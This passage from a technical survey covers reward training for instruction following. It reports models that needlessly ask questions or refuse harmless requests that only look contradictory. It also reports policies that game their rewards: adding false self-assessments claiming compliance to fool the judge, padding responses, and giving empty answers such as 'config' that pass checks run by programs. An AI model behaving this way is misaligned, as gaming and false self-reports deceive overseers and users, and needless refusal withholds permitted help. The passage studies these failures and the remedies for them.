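| GPT-4o | 1% / 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% / 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% / 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% / 84% | 22% |

Without the prompt, none of the models asked about conflict-free instructions. With it, unnecessary questions would outnumber useful ones in practice, because most instructions have no conflicting constraints. If 5% of requests contained a contradiction, GPT-4o would rightly ask about 4.8% of all requests and needlessly ask about another 38%, so 89% of its questions would be unnecessary.

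Training can produce a similar problem. One part of IH-Challenge consists of harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Refusing counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out of training, the model followed the higher-ranking source slightly more often (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. Refusing, like asking, lets a model earn reward by treating harmless requests as conflicts.

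Training data therefore need instructions that look contradictory but are compatible, and the model should receive a lower reward for objecting to them. Half of the examples in VerIH are compatible, and about 40% of the turns in StateIF's simulations contain no conflict. StateIF also subtracts reward when the model's reasoning mentions a constraint that nobody gave or a change that nobody made. The penalty grows with the share of claims that are unsupported.

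The size of the penalty may matter less under GRPO. Suppose a correct objection earns a and a false one loses b. A policy that maximizes average reward should object when the probability of a real conflict is above b / (a + b), which is 80% if b = 4a. But if the responses in a group differ only in whether they object, GRPO's normalization cancels a in contradictory prompts and b in compatible ones. The balance between objecting and complying then depends on how many prompts of each kind the training data contain. The designer can preserve the effect of a and b by skipping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does.

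The reward should also require the response to identify the conflicting constraints, as SEIF's Filter must. Otherwise, a general warning such as "Some of your requirements may conflict" would earn credit on every contradictory prompt without helping the user. For the price-rise request, a response should get credit only if it points out that the message can't be both at most 80 words and at least 120 words long.

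## Judge errors and gaming of the rubric

The previous sections mostly assumed that the verifier's verdicts were correct. For soft constraints, the verifier is a judge that makes mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Even when the verifier is perfectly accurate, a policy can exploit omissions in the rubric.

### How often judges are right about one criterion

He et al. trained a judge for RIFL that could check thousands of generated rubrics, and compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Its F1 score rose from 0.515 before training to 0.656 after fine-tuning on expert verdicts and 0.728 after a further round of reinforcement learning, but the finished judge still made many mistakes.

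*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh et al., 2026) tested judges on 653 constraints from 141 instructions. Human annotators labelled each constraint as met, partly met or missed. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the annotators on 85.8% of the constraints, but a judge that labelled every constraint as met would have scored 85.0%, because the responses met 555 of the 653.

Lee and colleagues therefore also averaged the F1 scores for the three labels, which gives rare labels as much influence as common ones. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.31 on this measure. The judges scored between 0.44 and 0.64, so they detect failures, but not reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, although its plain accuracy was only 82.8%. Judges had the most trouble with partly met constraints, which they tended to pass.

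This leniency affects rubrics with yes/no criteria. Response A to the price-rise instruction gives two of the three reasons. If a judge passes it on c2 by mistake, A's fractional reward rises from 0.75 to 1. The GRPO advantage of B, the only message with all three reasons, then falls from +1.00 to +0.30.

Judges can also give different verdicts when they grade the same response more than once. Over five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 2.9% of constraints, GPT-5.2 on 9.5%, and the small open model Llama 3.2 3B on 35.4%. Allowing GPT-5.2 to reason made its verdicts slightly more accurate but raised the inconsistent share to 14.7%.

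IF-RewardBench separates accuracy on satisfied constraints from accuracy on violated ones. Wen and colleagues also measured how well each judge's scores ranked several responses to the same instruction, which is what GRPO needs from a judge. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement with the human ranking, and 0 means no relation. The human row comes from annotators who had not worked on the reference labels:

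| Judge | F1, satisfied constraints | F1, violated constraints | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 | 0.230 |

All the judges recognized satisfied constraints fairly well. They differed mainly in how well they detected violations, and the models small enough to run on every training sample missed the most. Constraints on style and situation were the hardest to judge, while counts and formats were easier. Judges also did worse on responses from stronger models, so a judge's accuracy may fall as the policy improves.

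Taking the majority vote over seven judgments raised GLM-4.6's ranking correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, but further votes brought no improvement.

### How judge errors combine

Suppose a judge wrongly fails 5% of the constraints that a response meets, and its errors are independent. A response that meets all ten of its constraints then has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting the all-or-nothing reward, while its expected fractional reward is 0.95. With 20 constraints, that chance falls to 36%, but the expected fractional reward stays the same.

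GRPO's normalization removes part of the much greater protection against judge errors that the fractional reward seems to offer. In about 98% of groups of eight responses that all satisfy the ten constraints, the judge's errors produce unequal scores under either reward, and GRPO scales the differences up to full-sized advantages. Training then makes some perfect responses less likely because of these errors alone.

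The signal weakens further when the judge also passes violations. If it passes 40% of them, meeting a criterion raises that criterion's expected credit by 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, instead of by 1 with a perfect judge. A response that misses one of the ten constraints then gets the all-or-nothing reward 25% of the time, compared with 60% for a response that meets all ten.

Random judge errors slow training without changing its direction, because better responses still get higher rewards on average. Errors that depend on how a response is written are more dangerous. If a certain phrase makes the judge more likely to answer "yes", the policy will learn to use it.

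### Exploiting the judge

This happened in RIFL, where the policy began to add long assessments of its own answers, saying they followed the instructions. For the price-rise request, such a response might end with "This warm message covers all three reasons in under 80 words", whether or not that was true. This sentence is useless to the customer but can lead the judge to mark the response as compliant.

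He et al. added two criteria to the rubrics to penalize self-assessments and other stray text. Because RIFL uses the all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails either criterion gets no reward. This remedy takes little effort, but it covers only tricks the developers have noticed.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from exploiting the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training.

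Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Suppose the judge newly credits 20 price-rise messages with giving all three reasons. If the whole panel finds that 13 of them don't, the rate is 65%.

| Domain and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
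|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise without exploitation, because random wrong passes make up a larger share of the new credit when real progress slows. But results on HealthBench, an outside test, also suggest exploitation. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% even though its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6%. The exploitation rate rose similarly when the medical run was repeated with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

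The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The examples below apply their categories to the price-rise message:

| Why the judge answered "yes" | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The response met only part of the criterion | 36.0% | The message gives two of the three reasons |
| The judge filled in something unstated | 34.6% | The message mentions "rising costs", and the judge infers dearer ingredients |
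| The response was only close to what the criterion required | 29.4% | The message mentions "caring for the planet" instead of recyclable packaging |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Atomic criteria, which have only one part each, might prevent many of the errors in which a judge overlooks part of a criterion.

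### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

Consider this response to the price-rise instruction:

> Dear friends, your weekly box will soon cost a little more. Ingredients have become more expensive, we're paying our drivers more, and we've switched to recyclable packaging. Thank you for cooking with us!

The message is short and warm, gives all three reasons and avoids "sorry", so a perfect judge would pass it on all four constraints. But it leaves out the new price and the date of the change, which customers need to know. Improving the judge would not fix this, because neither is in the rubric.

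Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this second failure by comparing the untrained medical model with the one trained under GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
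|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. The policy met more of the criteria that asked for content, but its success rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

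The experiment doesn't establish the cause, since the researchers didn't train on a more balanced rubric. For judging without a rubric, they also told the judges to rank a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favoured the untrained model somewhat.

The overall rating, measured with GPT-5.4 alone, fell less with the better training judge, by 0.95 points under GPT-OSS-120B compared with 2.26 under GPT-4o-mini. In science, the declines were 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. The two failures therefore add to each other, and a better judge removes only one of them. ProRubric reports a similar decline in medicine when separate criteria are summed.

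### Program-checked constraints

Using programs to check constraints removes most judge errors, since programs rarely misjudge a word count, but a program that counts words doesn't check whether they answer the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (October 2026), Yoon, Seo and colleagues found responses to IFBench prompts that received full credit despite having almost no content.

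In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in its answer. It returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judges gave this response an average of 2 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint. Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers.

Training on the programs' results makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues used the fractional reward to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. On average, the IFBench pass rate rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, one policy answered only "config".

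The programs' verdicts were correct, so these cases are another example of an incomplete rubric. Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen general quality fall after this kind of training, and the newer study shows how extreme the shortcut can become.

### What each remedy can fix

The table compares the main remedies. Those that need more explanation follow below it.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
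|---|---|---|
| A more accurate judge | Exploiting the judge | Anything missing from the rubric |
| Extra criteria against known tricks | Either failure, after someone has noticed it | New tricks |
| CALIF | Meeting program-checked constraints without answering the request | False statements; some loss of constraint satisfaction |
| Rubric Dropout | Shortcuts that rely on particular criteria | Requirements that no criterion covers |
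| Monitoring during training | Undetected exploitation | Repairing the reward |

#### CALIF: rewarding an answer to the request

CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following) is the remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose for program-checked rewards. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator doesn't depend on the response. The first factor is the probability that the response meets the constraints, which the programs check. The second is the probability of the response given only the request, which the ordinary reward ignores. For example, "Config" is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation.

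CALIF estimates the second factor with the original model, from before reinforcement learning. It calculates ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the response given the request without its constraints. A value closer to 0 means a more predictable response. Two responses that the original model wrote before training set the permitted range:

- ℓ₀ is the value for its response to the request with the constraints;
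- ℓ₁ is the value for its response to the request alone.

If r is the share of constraints met and ℓ₀ is below ℓ₁, the reward is

R = r if ℓ < ℓ₀

R = r + α if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0

R = 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

with α set to 0.1. Suppose the price-rise request had only its two hard constraints, at most 80 words and no "sorry", and the range ran from −1.5 to −0.8:

| Response | Constraints met | ℓ | Reward |
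|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| A proper message | 2 of 2 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| One stock phrase, repeated ten times | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The bonus is small, but if a group contains only responses like the first two, GRPO turns the difference of 0.1 into full-sized advantages. This may explain why every value of α from 0.001 to 1 preserved quality in the experiments. The training prompts had at most five constraints, so each was worth at least 0.2 and the bonus couldn't outweigh it. On a rubric with more than ten criteria, the bonus could outweigh a criterion because each would be worth less than 0.1.

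Both limits matter, as tests with Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench showed:

| Training | Pass rate | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood, no limits | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
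| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without any limits, the policy learned to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. Without the lower limit, it went back to very short answers. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model could not replace the limits, because the setting that preserved quality left the pass rate at 23.0%.

Across the five configurations, CALIF raised the average pass rate from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59. The ordinary reward raised the pass rate by more than twice as much, but part of that gain came from answers like "config".

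Results on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench are better evidence, because these benchmarks also check whether the response does what the user asked. CALIF beat the untrained model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on constraints alone did so in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, since they cover nine related scores for each of five configurations. Some improvements were still substantial, with Tülu 3's pass rate on AdvancedIF's single requests rising from 27.7% to 32.9%.

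CALIF needs no judge during training, but it assumes that the original model already answers the request well. A fluent answer with a false claim can fall within the permitted range.

#### Rubric Dropout: changing the criteria at each step

A policy can exploit a criterion most easily when every training step rewards it in the same way, so *Rubric Dropout* leaves out random criteria at each step. It scores all responses in a group with the same reduced rubric. Otherwise, one response might score higher than another only because its criteria were easier.

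The method always keeps at least three criteria, so it can drop only one from the price-rise rubric. If it drops the word limit, B has the highest advantage in the group, at +1.41. If it drops the reasons, A gets +1.73 and B gets −0.58, because B's complete list doesn't affect its reward in that step. Such reversals even out only over many steps. The rubrics in the experiments were much longer, averaging nearly 30 criteria.

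To measure exploitation, the researchers had two judges grade the policy every 20 steps on prompts from outside the training data: the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. With ordinary training on medical prompts, an eight-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points, which a constant difference in strictness couldn't explain.

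The table shows the stronger judge's scores. The peak is the best result at any point in ordinary training, and the other columns are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| Test and model size | Ordinary training, peak | Ordinary training, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
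| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In every row, ordinary training peaked above the late scores with dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would therefore have produced a better model, especially in science, though finding the peak requires a trustworthy signal.

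The medical gains are also uncertain, because almost every result comes from a single run. A repeat of the 50% run for the 4B medical model scored 23.1, no better than ordinary training. Dropping groups of similar criteria together beat independent dropout in all six settings of the main comparison, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But in the one setting with repeated runs, the better independent run (26.2) beat both grouped runs (25.9 and 25.1). The science gains of up to seven points are more convincing.

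The same experiments raise a doubt about giving more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. A version of POW3R without its category shares and smoothing scored 27.0 on the 8B medical test, below ordinary training. The researchers suggest that such weights can concentrate training on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

#### Detecting exploitation during training

The gap between two judges is one warning sign, but the stronger judge is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They show the policy the rubric and sample responses, then compare how likely those responses are with and without the rubric in view:

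gap = average of [log π(response | prompt) − log π(response | prompt, rubric)]

with both terms averaged per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. It can therefore suggest when to stop. It can't reveal an incomplete rubric, because it treats the rubric as the target.

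In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues studied judge bias by planting it in the reward. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, certain words or a certain format. Because they knew the bias, they could see when the policy began to exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B on the *VerIF* training set and on HealthBench, and the policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs.

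It also damaged instruction following. After training on the *VerIF* data, the model scored 33.3% on IFBench without a planted bias, 27.3% with a bias for certain words and 23.7% with a bias for self-praise. The untrained model scored 31.7%.

Exploitation began earliest for features that already tended to appear in good responses. On the *VerIF* data, exploitation of certain words began around step 116. Exploitation of self-praise, which at first appeared more often in poor responses, began around step 478. A short trial run could therefore miss the kind of self-assessment that RIFL's policy learned to write.

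Wang and colleagues then built a language-model agent that searches training logs for exploitation. It receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the planted bias. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. Across the six runs, its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

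All six runs in this comparison contained exploitation, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A real judge may also have several biases at once, which would be harder to untangle than a single planted one. When the agent finds a shortcut, the developers still have to change the judge or rubric themselves.
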